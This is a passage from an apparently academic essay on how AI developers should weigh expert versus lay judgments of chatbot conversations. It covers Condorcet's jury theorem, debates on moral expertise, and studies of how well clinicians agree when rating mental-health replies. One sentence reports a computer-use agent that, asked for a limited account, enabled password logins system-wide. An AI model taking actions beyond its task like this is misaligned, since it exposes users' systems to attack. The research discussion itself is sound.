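The expert's verdict also replaces only those of the layperson's reasons that fall within the expert's field. The patient with the 4,000 pills can still use other knowledge, such as the fact that nobody has ever heard of such a prescription, which suggests that other doctors would reject it. Grundmann accepts that a patient in a community cut off from all other medical information might have no rational ground for disbelieving the doctor, although he allows that taking the pills might require more justification than believing the advice. It is hard to accept that such a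 patient would have no ground for disbelief, but most people who use a chatbot can find out what other doctors think, so few of them are in that position.

The condition about evidence causes more trouble in practice. Constantin and Grundmann discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson who looks up on a clear night and sees no comet. Constantin and Grundmann say that the question has then left the astronomer's domain, because anyone can check it by looking. Jäger finds this odd, since an astronomer whose prediction came true would also lose authority over everyone who saw the comet.

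An expert judging an AI conversation often sees only the transcript, so it is common for the user to have evidence the expert lacks. A parent who saw the child swallow a penny, not a button battery, knows something the physician doesn't, and preemption doesn't require the parent to ignore it. The sensible course is to tell the physician and listen to the revised verdict. That isn't possible when a reviewer reads the transcript a month later and can't ask the parent anything.

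### One expert against many lay judges

Developers typically have many lay ratings and few expert ones, and a crowd can be right more often than any of its members. The French mathematician Condorcet showed why in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each judge has the same probability *p* of being right, and the judges err independently. With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2%. So the majority is right 64.8% of the time, which is already better than one judge alone. For any odd number of judges *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

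P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up the terms from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where *k* is the number of judges who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*.

| Number of lay judges | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 25 | 85% | 31% |
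| 101 | 98% | 16% |

If lay judges are independent and each is right about 60% of the time, the majority of 17 is more accurate than one expert who is right 80% of the time. A developer could respond by hiring more experts. The majority of three independent experts, each right 80% of the time, would be right about 90% of the time, and it would take roughly 40 lay judges to match them.

If a shared misconception lowers each lay judge's accuracy to 45%, as in the last column, a majority of 25 is right only 31% of the time, and adding more judges makes the majority less accurate. So a developer can't know whether a bigger crowd will help until it knows whether individual judges are right more than half the time on that kind of question.

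The size of the majority matters too. Under the same assumptions, each vote from a 60% judge multiplies the odds of an answer by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), while the 80% expert's vote multiplies them by 4. If 25 lay judges split 13 to 12, their lead of one vote is worth 1.5, so the expert should be believed. If they split 15 to 10, their lead of five is worth about 7.6 and outweighs the expert's vote. Grundmann, who defends deference, accepts this kind of result. If 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time did the same sum independently and all got the same answer, he would believe them over an expert who is right 90% of the time. His example depends on their unanimity, because if each were right 51% of the time, a simple majority of about a thousand would be right only about 74% of the time.

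All these figures depend on one judge's mistake not making another's more likely, since otherwise the probabilities couldn't simply be multiplied. Suppose lay judges are right 75% of the time on half of the questions, but a common misconception lowers this to 45% on the other half. Each judge is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority of 25 is now right about 65% of the time instead of 85%, because the misconception leads many judges to err on the same questions. The expert, who is right 80% of the time, is then more reliable than the majority.

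People in real crowds often don't judge independently. Those who grew up with the same home remedies will make the same mistakes about them, and a fluent, kindly answer can win over many readers at once. Professions have the same problem. Physicians learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, so when a guideline is wrong, three physicians may be little better than one. They may also share a prejudice, such as the distrust of AI that perhaps influenced the physicians' ratings in the study by Shekar and colleagues.

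### The argument in Cases A and B

In Case A, the question of what broth does to a newborn has a correct answer, and the physician is far more likely than the parent to know it. The parent can recognize this without medical training, by checking the physician's license or asking another physician. Grundmann's conditions also hold, unless the parent knows something about this baby that the physician doesn't. The parent should therefore defer.

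A thousand approving parents wouldn't change that, because their approval all comes from the custom of giving broth to the sick. Each parent may also be right well under half the time on this kind of question. If the physicians in Shekar's study rated the answers correctly, a lay reader had only about a 13% chance of spotting a bad one, and a majority of 25 independent readers like that would almost never spot it. Even if the physicians were too harsh, the true chance would have to be almost four times as high, above 50%, before adding readers made the majority more accurate.

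Case B puts the first three premises in doubt. Some of its questions have correct answers, such as whether a third referral leads more people to call a crisis line. The question of how much privacy to give up for a little more safety may not have one, and even if it does, there may be no experts on it. Grundmann requires that the evidence not allow several equally rational answers, and the privacy question seems unlikely to meet that condition. Hexsel limits deference to fields whose experts hold a substantial number of true beliefs, and says that laypeople shouldn't simply defer to philosophers about philosophy.

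The clinician's advantage also has limits. Grundmann grants that a physician who has scanned your brain can't overrule you about whether you are in pain, because only you have access to the pain. The user in Case B likewise knows better than the clinician whether the conversation was comforting that night. But the user doesn't have the same authority on how likely they are to attempt suicide next week, because people in a crisis can be badly mistaken about that and a clinician may have seen hundreds of similar cases.

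As for premise 3, the user can check that the clinician has a license, but a license is weak evidence that the clinician knows how persistent a chatbot should be. The profession hasn't settled that question, and the clinician has no track record on it. The user could reasonably defer to the clinician about the general risk of suicide, keep their own view of how the conversation felt, and still disagree about whether the chatbot should have pressed harder.

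A developer can't settle a disagreement about how much privacy to trade for safety by polling 25 raters. Condorcet's formula gives the probability that a majority has found the correct answer, so it doesn't apply if the question has no correct answer. In that case, the poll shows only what the 25 raters prefer.

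## Whether ethicists judge right and wrong better

Medical training doesn't prepare the clinician in Case B to judge how much privacy to give up for a little more safety, but moral philosophers spend their careers on questions like this. A developer might therefore defer to ethicists about Case B as the specialists in values, as it would defer to a pediatrician about the broth. That makes sense only if ethicists get such questions right more often than other people do.

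### What a moral expert would be good at

"Moral expert" can mean someone who reliably reaches correct verdicts about right and wrong, someone who is skilled at moral argument, or someone who behaves well. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, distinguish people who know more about morality from people who act better than most, and argue that neither kind of expertise reduces to the other. For example, a volunteer who has answered a crisis line for ten years may sense when to press a caller and when to keep quiet without being able to state a principle behind it, while an ethics professor who knows all the principles may handle the same calls badly.

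Someone can know more about morality in two senses, which *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) calls "strong" and "weak" expertise. A strong expert knows the correct moral position and draws true conclusions from it, while a weak expert knows several positions that might be correct and can work out what follows from each. Only a strong expert could give a developer a verdict to defer to. Mintz-Woo thinks philosophers are well placed to be weak experts, but sees no reliable way to tell which group of people holds correct moral beliefs more often.

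This is a problem for the argument from track records, which requires that lay judges can identify the better judge. Bina and colleagues point out that the usual signs of expertise (past success, qualifications, reputation and agreement among experts) work only where people agree on what counts as success. People who disagree about Case B also disagree about what counts as success.

Most philosophers believe their own profession has moral expertise. Bina and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of more than 4,000 philosophers in almost 100 countries. Nearly 40% thought philosophers had superior analytical skills on moral matters, and nearly 50% thought they had both those skills and better knowledge of the right thing to do.

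### Singer's case and Archard's reply

Philosophers used to be more modest about their expertise. C. D. Broad wrote that telling people what they ought to do was not part of a moral philosopher's job, because philosophers had no special information about right and wrong. Peter Singer challenged this view in a short 1972 article, *Moral Experts*, and Singer (2024) calls the change in moral philosophy since then startling.

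Singer grants that some moral questions are easy. Gilbert Ryle had argued that knowing right from wrong is largely a matter of caring about it, so an honest person isn't an expert in anything. Singer agrees that caring is essential, but says it doesn't tell people what to do when honesty conflicts with charity. For example, they may have to decide whether to tell a wealthy man that he overpaid them or send the money to famine relief. Deciding whether to eat meat also takes work. People need to know how much animals can suffer, how farms treat them, and how a vegetarian diet would affect human health and the world's food supply. They must then combine these facts with their moral views and watch for the bias that comes from liking meat. Singer concludes that a person who knows moral concepts and arguments and has plenty of time should reach a well-founded answer more often than someone who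 lacks both the knowledge and the time.

Mintz-Woo objects to counting time as part of expertise, since expert cooks and chess players are faster than novices. That is right about skill, but a developer cares about getting an accurate verdict, whatever makes it accurate. If the accuracy comes mostly from time spent thinking about the case, the developer could get much of the benefit by paying a lay panel to spend a week on Case B.

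*Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* (Lohmar, 2021) argues that the time moral philosophers spend on moral questions makes them more reliable than the average person, though not necessarily as reliable as doctors or engineers. Suppose you spend a month deciding how much to give to charity, gathering facts, checking yourself for bias and talking to people you respect. You do this because you expect your future self to judge the question better than you do now. Moral philosophers have already done this kind of preparation for many moral questions, and they also have training in logic, a large literature, and colleagues who criticize their drafts. The inference is plausible, but it relies on how much better prepared people seem, and people can feel better prepared without being more accurate. Nobody has compared philosophers' moral verdicts with the right answers, as one could compare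 a doctor's diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have.

Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects several familiar objections to moral expertise, including that philosophers disagree too much. Archard's own objection is that modern philosophers ultimately ground their theories in common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by, so ethicists start from the same precepts as everyone else. They would give up a theory that implied it was acceptable for a chatbot to encourage a suicidal user to die. Archard allows that philosophers may have a limited expertise, because only they can develop the precepts into a full set of judgments, but thinks they shouldn't want other people to defer to it, for reasons of autonomy and democracy.

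Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, rejects the argument from common-sense morality and defends the claim in the title. Whether Archard or Gordon is right depends on how hard it is to apply the precepts of common-sense morality to a particular case. Archard's argument requires that people who know the precepts can apply them about as well as a philosopher can, while the case for moral experts requires that applying them to hard cases takes a skill people don't pick up in ordinary life.

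A shared starting point doesn't guarantee equal skill. Anyone who can add and subtract has the arithmetic for a tax return, but accountants still make fewer mistakes. A 2016 Oxford University Press blog post quotes Jeff McMahan, an Oxford moral philosopher, as saying that people with firm views on abortion or euthanasia who haven't studied the underlying philosophy "should be much more sceptical about their own beliefs." Even if he is right, doubting lay judgments is no reason to trust an ethicist's. Respecting people's choices and not abandoning someone in danger are both common sense, and in Case B they conflict. An ethicist can describe this conflict more exactly than most people, but it is much less clear that an ethicist can weigh the two sides more accurately.

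### Taking a moral verdict on trust

Even if ethicists were more reliable, deferring to them might still seem wrong in a way that deferring to a physician does not. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) describes someone who asks a friend whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody minds if they take the friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but it seems odd to take the friend's word, without hearing any reasons, on whether eating them is wrong.

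Sarah McGrath presented the oddness of deferring to others on moral questions as a puzzle for moral realists, who believe there are moral facts. If some of those facts are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem as normal as deferring to a geographer. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests we are suspicious because we would be deferring to someone no better placed to judge than we are. If so, the suspicion should fade once an ethicist has proved to be a better judge.

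Hills thinks moral understanding would still be missing. People who understand why an action is wrong can follow an explanation, put it in their own words, get from the reasons to the conclusion and back, and do the same for similar cases. People acquire these abilities mainly through practice, so they don't get them from a bare verdict. Hills also holds that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Shopkeepers who give correct change only because somebody told them it was right are doing the right thing, but their action lacks moral worth. McGrath holds a similar view, according to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*.

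None of this rules out deference. Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgment may do better by finding someone to tell them what to do. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but often fails to recognize it. Jones thinks Peter should believe the women who point it out. Howell, in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, suggests that deferring may be less than ideal but still almost always better than risking a serious wrong.

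Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that moral deference is a special problem, because people rely on each other's moral judgment all the time. A couple who wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer parents for more wedding money may consult a friend, since their own interests could bias them. Some people are also better at recognizing unfairness, just as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Sliwa argues that some examples disturb us for reasons other than the deference itself. If a man phones a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child is worth ruining a suit, we are disturbed that he didn't already know.

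Sliwa's defense of moral deference is convincing, but it gives little reason to defer to ethicists in particular. On Sliwa's account, moral skill comes partly from experience with a particular kind of case. Growing up with many siblings may sharpen a person's sense of fairness, and a student from a minority group may recognize a racist remark that classmates miss. By the same reasoning, someone who has lived through a suicidal crisis may be the best judge of whether another referral would have felt like pressure in Case B.

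David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people sometimes have a duty to defer to a moral expert who is less likely to be mistaken than they are, because other things being equal, they ought to minimize their risk of doing wrong. Enoch traces the remaining discomfort with deference to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgment. We want people to respond to what makes an action wrong, such as another person's fear, but someone who defers may know only that the action is wrong.

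Enoch's argument seems stronger for a developer than for a private individual. A company that defers may lose some moral credit, but its users suffer the consequences if it judges badly for itself. The argument still works only if the company can identify an expert who is less likely to err. Hills's point about understanding also matters in practice, because a company that knows only that an ethicist called Case B harmful can't tell what its chatbot should do for a user who declines the crisis line out of fear of the police, or who declines it for the third night in a row. To handle those cases, it needs to know the ethicist's reasons.

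### Experiments on philosophers

Researchers can't check moral verdicts against agreed answers, so they have tested whether irrelevant details influence philosophers less than other people. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* describes how an analogy with mathematics and physics makes this seem likely. Untrained people's mistakes in those fields don't cast doubt on expert judgments, so perhaps unreliable lay intuitions about morality don't cast doubt on philosophers' intuitions.

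The first results were discouraging. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and the order influenced all the groups' judgments about equally. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect. 62% of the philosophers endorsed it after seeing the cases in one order, compared with 46% after another.

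Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects for a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They read about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone saves the five by shoving a hiker into its path. Some participants saw a variant of Push in which a trapdoor drops the victim.

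On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed one of the other cases, a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations. The order alone moved the average rating from slightly good to slightly bad. Philosophers shifted about as much as non-philosophers. Among 99 professors who specialized in ethics, 26% gave both of their cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The order effect was larger among the ethicists, but that difference could be due to chance.

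The participants also chose between two programs for a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One program would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when it described the same outcomes as lives saved. The figures for the non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

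Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to reflect on each case and consider other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took up to twice as long, but the effects didn't shrink. Philosophers who knew the puzzles well, claimed expertise on them or already had a settled opinion did no better. The order of the cases no longer had a clear effect on philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect (59% in one order, 62% in the other), which was the only encouraging result.

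In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases, using one scenario for each. In one scenario, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that will send it toward a fisherman. The question mentioned either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. This wording significantly influenced the laypeople but not the philosophers. A version of the disaster choice influenced both groups. In the other three scenarios, neither group showed a significant bias by the usual standard. By a looser standard, laypeople showed four of the five biases and philosophers showed three.

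The shark result is therefore the only visible evidence of an advantage for philosophers, and it is uncertain. Finding a significant effect in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. Across all five scenarios, the effect was smaller for philosophers, but not significantly so. Wiegmann also acknowledged that the shark result would no longer be significant after correcting for testing several biases at once.

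As with the lay ratings of harmful prompts, inconsistency limits how accurate a judge can be, though consistency doesn't prove accuracy. If the disaster choice has one right answer regardless of wording, the philosophers chose it on average about 56% of the time if it is the gamble and 44% if it is the safe program, both close to chance. But both programs save 200 people on average, so perhaps either choice is acceptable and the wording only influenced which one the philosophers picked.

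People also gave these answers in a minute or so. An ethicist who reviews Case B properly can read the transcript several times, ask the clinician how great the danger was, and show a draft to colleagues. This is much closer to the preparation Lohmar describes, and the experiments didn't test it. Some evidence suggests that philosophers are good at parts of this work. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite studies in which philosophers did better on math problems where the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong, and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than comparison groups.

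If a developer paid ethicists to rate hundreds of transcripts at a minute each, the ethicists would be making the kind of judgment that proved unstable in the experiments. An alarming transcript might make the next one look mild, or make the reviewer stricter about both. The developer should at least show reviewers the transcripts in different orders and check whether their verdicts change.

### Criteria instead of verdicts

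Some researchers now use ethicists' criteria for good reasoning instead of their verdicts. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote such criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Some dilemmas involve an AI advising a person, and others an AI acting on its own.

An expert wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, such as identifying a relevant consideration or explaining a trade-off. Each criterion was weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the list and could change it. A language model uses the resulting 23,018 criteria to score other models' reasoning. When two experts independently checked a sample of answers against the criteria, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.75.

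The researchers also checked whether the criteria favored one side. For 30 of the dilemmas, some experts argued carefully for one conclusion and others argued just as carefully for the opposite one. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, not a significant difference. Philosophers can therefore agree fairly well on whether reasoning addresses the right considerations without agreeing on the answer. However, about 8% of the criteria concern whether the model's advice is illegal or harmful, and for those an expert still had to decide what counts as harm.

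In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one evaluated the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the models' answers with a reference such as crowd or expert opinion. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched the reference. Since reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, Snoswell and colleagues think evaluators should hold models to the standards people hold each other to. A model should avoid clearly unreasonable verdicts, give adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only reasonable mistakes.

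They also complain that nearly all the tests present cases with the morally relevant features already picked out. This matters for human reviewers too. A reviewer who reads a short summary of Case B learns at once that the user asked for privacy and was grateful, while one who reads the full transcript might have to notice a remark about pills forty messages earlier.

When ethicists write criteria, they use the skill they most plausibly have, which is argument, and they give developers the reasons that a bare verdict leaves out. But a chatbot has to either repeat the referral or drop it, and criteria that reward good arguments on both sides don't settle which it should do. Good reasoning also doesn't guarantee harmless conduct, and the user in Case B has to live with what the chatbot did. Snoswell and colleagues found no study that checked whether the reasons a model gives are what produced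 its verdict.

### An ethicist's contribution to Case B

The clinician objects, roughly, that the chatbot should have kept pressing because the user was in danger. An ethicist would notice that this argument needs two more premises. One is that pressing reduces the danger, which is still an open question for clinical research. The other is a moral premise, that the reduction is large enough to justify going against the user's wishes. The user's answer, that an adult is entitled to say no, also rests on an unstated assumption that a refusal during a crisis carries as much weight as one on an ordinary day.

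The ethicist could then draw out what each position implies. If a refusal always settles the matter, the chatbot should have dropped the subject even if the user had described a plan and the means to carry it out. If danger always outweighs a refusal, the chatbot should have continued through the tenth refusal, even if this drove the user away. The clinician and the user may both be unwilling to accept these implications, and might instead agree that the answer depends on how serious and immediate the danger was. They might also agree that the chatbot should have asked why the user declined, and then looked for help that kept the user's confidence.

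This would narrow the disagreement but might not end it. If the ethicist then gave a verdict, the developer could show the clinician and the user the argument for it. If neither can find a premise to reject, they have good reasons to accept the verdict and don't need to defer. If the user still cares more about privacy than the ethicist does, the ethicist's training is not evidence that the user is mistaken. Dowding separates authority in ethics from superior knowledge of what is moral, so an ethics committee might have some other claim to settle the matter. But it couldn't base that claim on knowing how much the user's privacy is worth.

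## When experts disagree with each other

The clinician who objects in Case B may have a colleague who reads the same transcript and thinks the chatbot did well. The user can't defer to both of them, and neither can a developer that has promised to follow clinical opinion. How much weight one expert's verdict deserves depends on how often experts disagree like this and why.

### Correcting agreement for chance

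The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other, because two judges who nearly always answer "harmless" will agree most of the time even if they never notice the same dangers. Measures of inter-rater reliability therefore usually subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce. For two judges, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

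κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge gave out verdicts at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two clinicians review the same 200 transcripts and agree on 150 of them, or 75%. OpenAI has reported a similar rate for clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's answers. The kappa for the two clinicians in this example depends on how often they call a transcript harmful.

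| | Each calls half of the transcripts harmful | Each calls 15% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 75 | 5 |
| Only one says harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Both say harmless | 75 | 145 |
| Observed agreement | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.02 |

In the middle column, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5. In the last column, chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, so kappa is 0.005 / 0.255, or about 0.02. Only 5 transcripts there get a flag from both clinicians, and chance alone would give 4.5, so a flag from one clinician is almost no evidence that the other will flag the same transcript.

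*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. The rarer one verdict is, the harder these levels are to reach. If the clinicians each called 15% of the transcripts harmful, they would have to agree on 87% of all transcripts to get a kappa of 0.5.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* agreed very little by this kind of measure. The researchers wrote prompts in which invented users described problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going over the scales, scoring practice replies and discussing their differences. Each then scored every reply alone, without knowing which model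 had written it, on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Two factors were how severe any harm could be and how likely it was, and the other six concerned quality, such as correctness and empathy.

The researchers measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. It was 0.186 for the severity of harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the correlations, but only to between 0.223 and 0.556.

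The psychiatrists agreed least about "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI and advised professional help when the user needed it. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4 for boundaries, and Psychiatrist C gave 163 of them (96%) a 2. In an interview afterward, C explained that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. C thought the reminder was essential because a chatbot can't know how isolated its users are or whom else they might consult. A only required that a reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

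The interviews also revealed broader differences in outlook. A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, and generally passed a harmless reply even if it did little good. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could fail by making them close the chat. C gave most weight to culture and stage of development, since a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another. The researchers regard all three outlooks as legitimate and doubt that more training or discussion would have settled the disagreement.

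### Weaknesses in the study

Because the study had only one psychiatrist per outlook, it can't distinguish a philosophy that many psychiatrists share from one person's habits. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once, so the study can't show how often they would have disagreed with themselves. And they described their outlooks after they had finished scoring, when it is easy to find a principle that fits the scores already given.

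The 96% figure is less striking than it looks because C gave a 2 for boundaries to 332 of the 360 replies (92%). C would therefore have given a 2 to most of the replies that A gave a 4, whatever A's reasons were. The scale also made disagreement more likely. A 2 was for a reply that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 was for one that stated its role clearly and recommended professional care. A reply that had no disclaimer, stayed within its role and suggested a therapist fits half of each description. Asking about disclaimers and overstepping separately might have removed some of the disagreement.

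A reliability coefficient also tends to be low when the replies don't differ much. On the two harm factors, the psychiatrists' average scores ran from 3.94 to 4.78 out of 5. If three raters give nearly everything a 4 or a 5, their scores will be close, but there is little difference between replies for them to agree about. *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well language models understand persuasion, omits agreement coefficients for one set of ratings for this reason. Across all the factors, the psychiatrists' scores for a reply lay on average about half a point from their mean, which suggests much less disagreement than a coefficient of 0.16 does.

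The researchers also seem to have read their harm scale backward. In the rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm and 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. But the researchers treat higher scores as more harmful and conclude that C, who averaged 4.73 for severity, found the replies more dangerous than the other two did. By the rubric, C found them the least dangerous. The rubric is the better guide because the psychiatrists had it in front of them as they scored, and it is hard to believe C thought nearly every reply might lead to a death. On this reading, all three psychiatrists thought the replies carried fairly little risk on average. The widest gaps were over boundaries, where A averaged 1.69 points more than C, and empathy, where the gap was 1.24.

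The researchers write in their abstract that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but the average deviation was slightly higher for hallucinations (0.602) than for suicidal thoughts (0.598) or self-harm (0.566). The gap between the top two is trivial, and the six most disputed individual replies all concerned suicide or self-harm. Even for ADHD, the least disputed subject, the average deviation was 0.461, so the psychiatrists disagreed only somewhat more on the subjects with the highest stakes.

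### Clinicians with detailed rubrics

Other clinicians have agreed more when they answered narrower questions. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ten clinicians reviewed 30 simulated conversations between chatbots and teenagers, with three clinicians on each. For each of 22 criteria, such as not diagnosing mental health conditions, they recorded whether it applied and, if so, whether the chatbot had met it, partly met it or missed it.

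At least two of the three clinicians gave the same answer for 612 of the 658 combinations of conversation and criterion. But most answers were that the criterion didn't apply, which makes agreement by chance likely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is like kappa but works for more than two judges, was only 0.55, even after two calibration sessions.

Mock and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differences in values, priorities and assumptions. They cite the psychiatrist study for this explanation and did not test it themselves, so their paper adds little independent support for it. Their clinicians struggled with how to balance asking about risks against raising worries the teenager might not have had. That is partly a factual question, because researchers could find out how often asking about risks creates new worries.

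Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, which validates VERA-MH, an automated safety test for chatbots. Six clinicians from the mental health company Spring Health rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users whose risk of suicide ranged from none to immediate. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human care. They chose between "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant". Alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82), and all three gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases (75%).

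When two of these clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which accounted for 27.5% of disagreements. Bentley and colleagues point out that, under their rubric, the answer to a single item can move a rating from one extreme to the other. On guidance to human care, for example, failing to give a valid 24-hour crisis line is enough for the harmful category. Two clinicians who see a conversation almost identically can therefore give opposite ratings if one of them overlooks a phone number.

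These clinicians were psychologists, counselors and family therapists, and their higher figure doesn't show that they agree more than psychiatrists do. They all worked for one company, trained on the rubric together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues accept that shared habits may have inflated the clinicians' agreement. The clinicians also used the whole scale, whereas the psychiatrists' harm scores were mostly near the top.

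An alpha of 0.77 also means only that the clinicians mostly agreed on whether a chatbot had met the rubric's criteria. Clinicians who applied this rubric to Case B might quickly agree that the chatbot's conduct was suboptimal, because chatbots lose points for doing little about a user's reasons for refusing help. But the rubric's writers had already decided that a chatbot should address those reasons, and whether it should is much of what the user and the clinician disagree about.

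### Harm done by agents

Experts disagree about harm outside mental health too. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a computer and sometimes cause damage nobody asked for. In one run, the user wanted an account with limited privileges, and the agent turned on password logins for the whole system, which made the system easier to attack. An automated evaluator flagged 166 runs as harmful, and three researchers checked each one. All three gave the same overall verdict on 70.5% of the runs (kappa 0.453).

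That kappa makes the researchers' agreement look worse than it was. The average pair agreed on about 80% of runs, but kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was high here because the evaluator had already picked out suspicious runs and the majority confirmed about 80% of them. Two judges who each call 80% of runs harmful will agree on 68% by chance.

The three researchers answered several questions about each run, so Jones and colleagues could see where the answers differed. All three agreed 94.6% of the time on whether the flagged event had happened, but only 81.2% of the time on whether it was genuinely harmful. They could see what had happened from the screenshots and the agent's actions, but to judge harm they had to work out what a reasonable user would have wanted. There was no real user to ask, because the instructions were variations on tasks from a test set.

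Judges agree much more when they have a written criterion for the case. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators checked 216 agent runs against case-specific safety criteria and agreed on 210. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two product-operations professionals used a safety protocol to judge 198 outputs from agents that operate phones, and their kappa was probably between 0.69 and 0.85. As with VERA-MH, whoever wrote the criteria had already made many of the difficult judgments.

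### Error, missing information and values

Two experts may reach opposite verdicts because one has made a mistake, because they lack information about the case, or because they care about different things. The layperson should respond differently to each of these causes.

Two experts may disagree because one made a mistake, such as missing a crisis line in a long transcript or misreading the scale. This is the least troubling cause, because there is a correct answer and more expert effort will probably find it. The developer can let the two experts compare notes or, if Condorcet's conditions hold, hire more experts and take a majority vote. The layperson can wait for the corrected verdict and defer to it.

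Experts can disagree because they are missing information, a problem Psychiatrist B described. The same reply might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and a rater who sees only the reply has to imagine who received it. Psychiatrists who picture different patients can each be right about the one they have in mind. A fourth psychiatrist would also have to imagine the patient, so it is better to learn about the real one, often by asking the user. Until then, the layperson should accept only a conditional verdict, for example that the reply was dangerous if the user had a stock of pills at home.

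Some of the missing information is unavailable to anyone. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgments of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met in person. In field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, agreement between clinicians (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. So if two clinicians disagree about what another referral would have done for the user in Case B, both may be guessing, and the user has little reason to adopt either guess.

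Experts whose values conflict could disagree even if they knew everything about the case and made no mistakes. Two clinicians might agree that the user had a 2% chance of attempting suicide that week and that another referral would have cut it to 1%. They could still disagree about whether that reduction was large enough to justify pressing someone who had said no. Clinical training doesn't settle that question, so the user has no reason to defer to either of them on it.

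Most real disagreements mix these causes, but researchers could partly separate them. They could have experts score the same transcripts again a month later to see how consistent each expert is, then give them the user's history and see whether their scores converge. Any disagreement that remained after both steps would more likely be about values.

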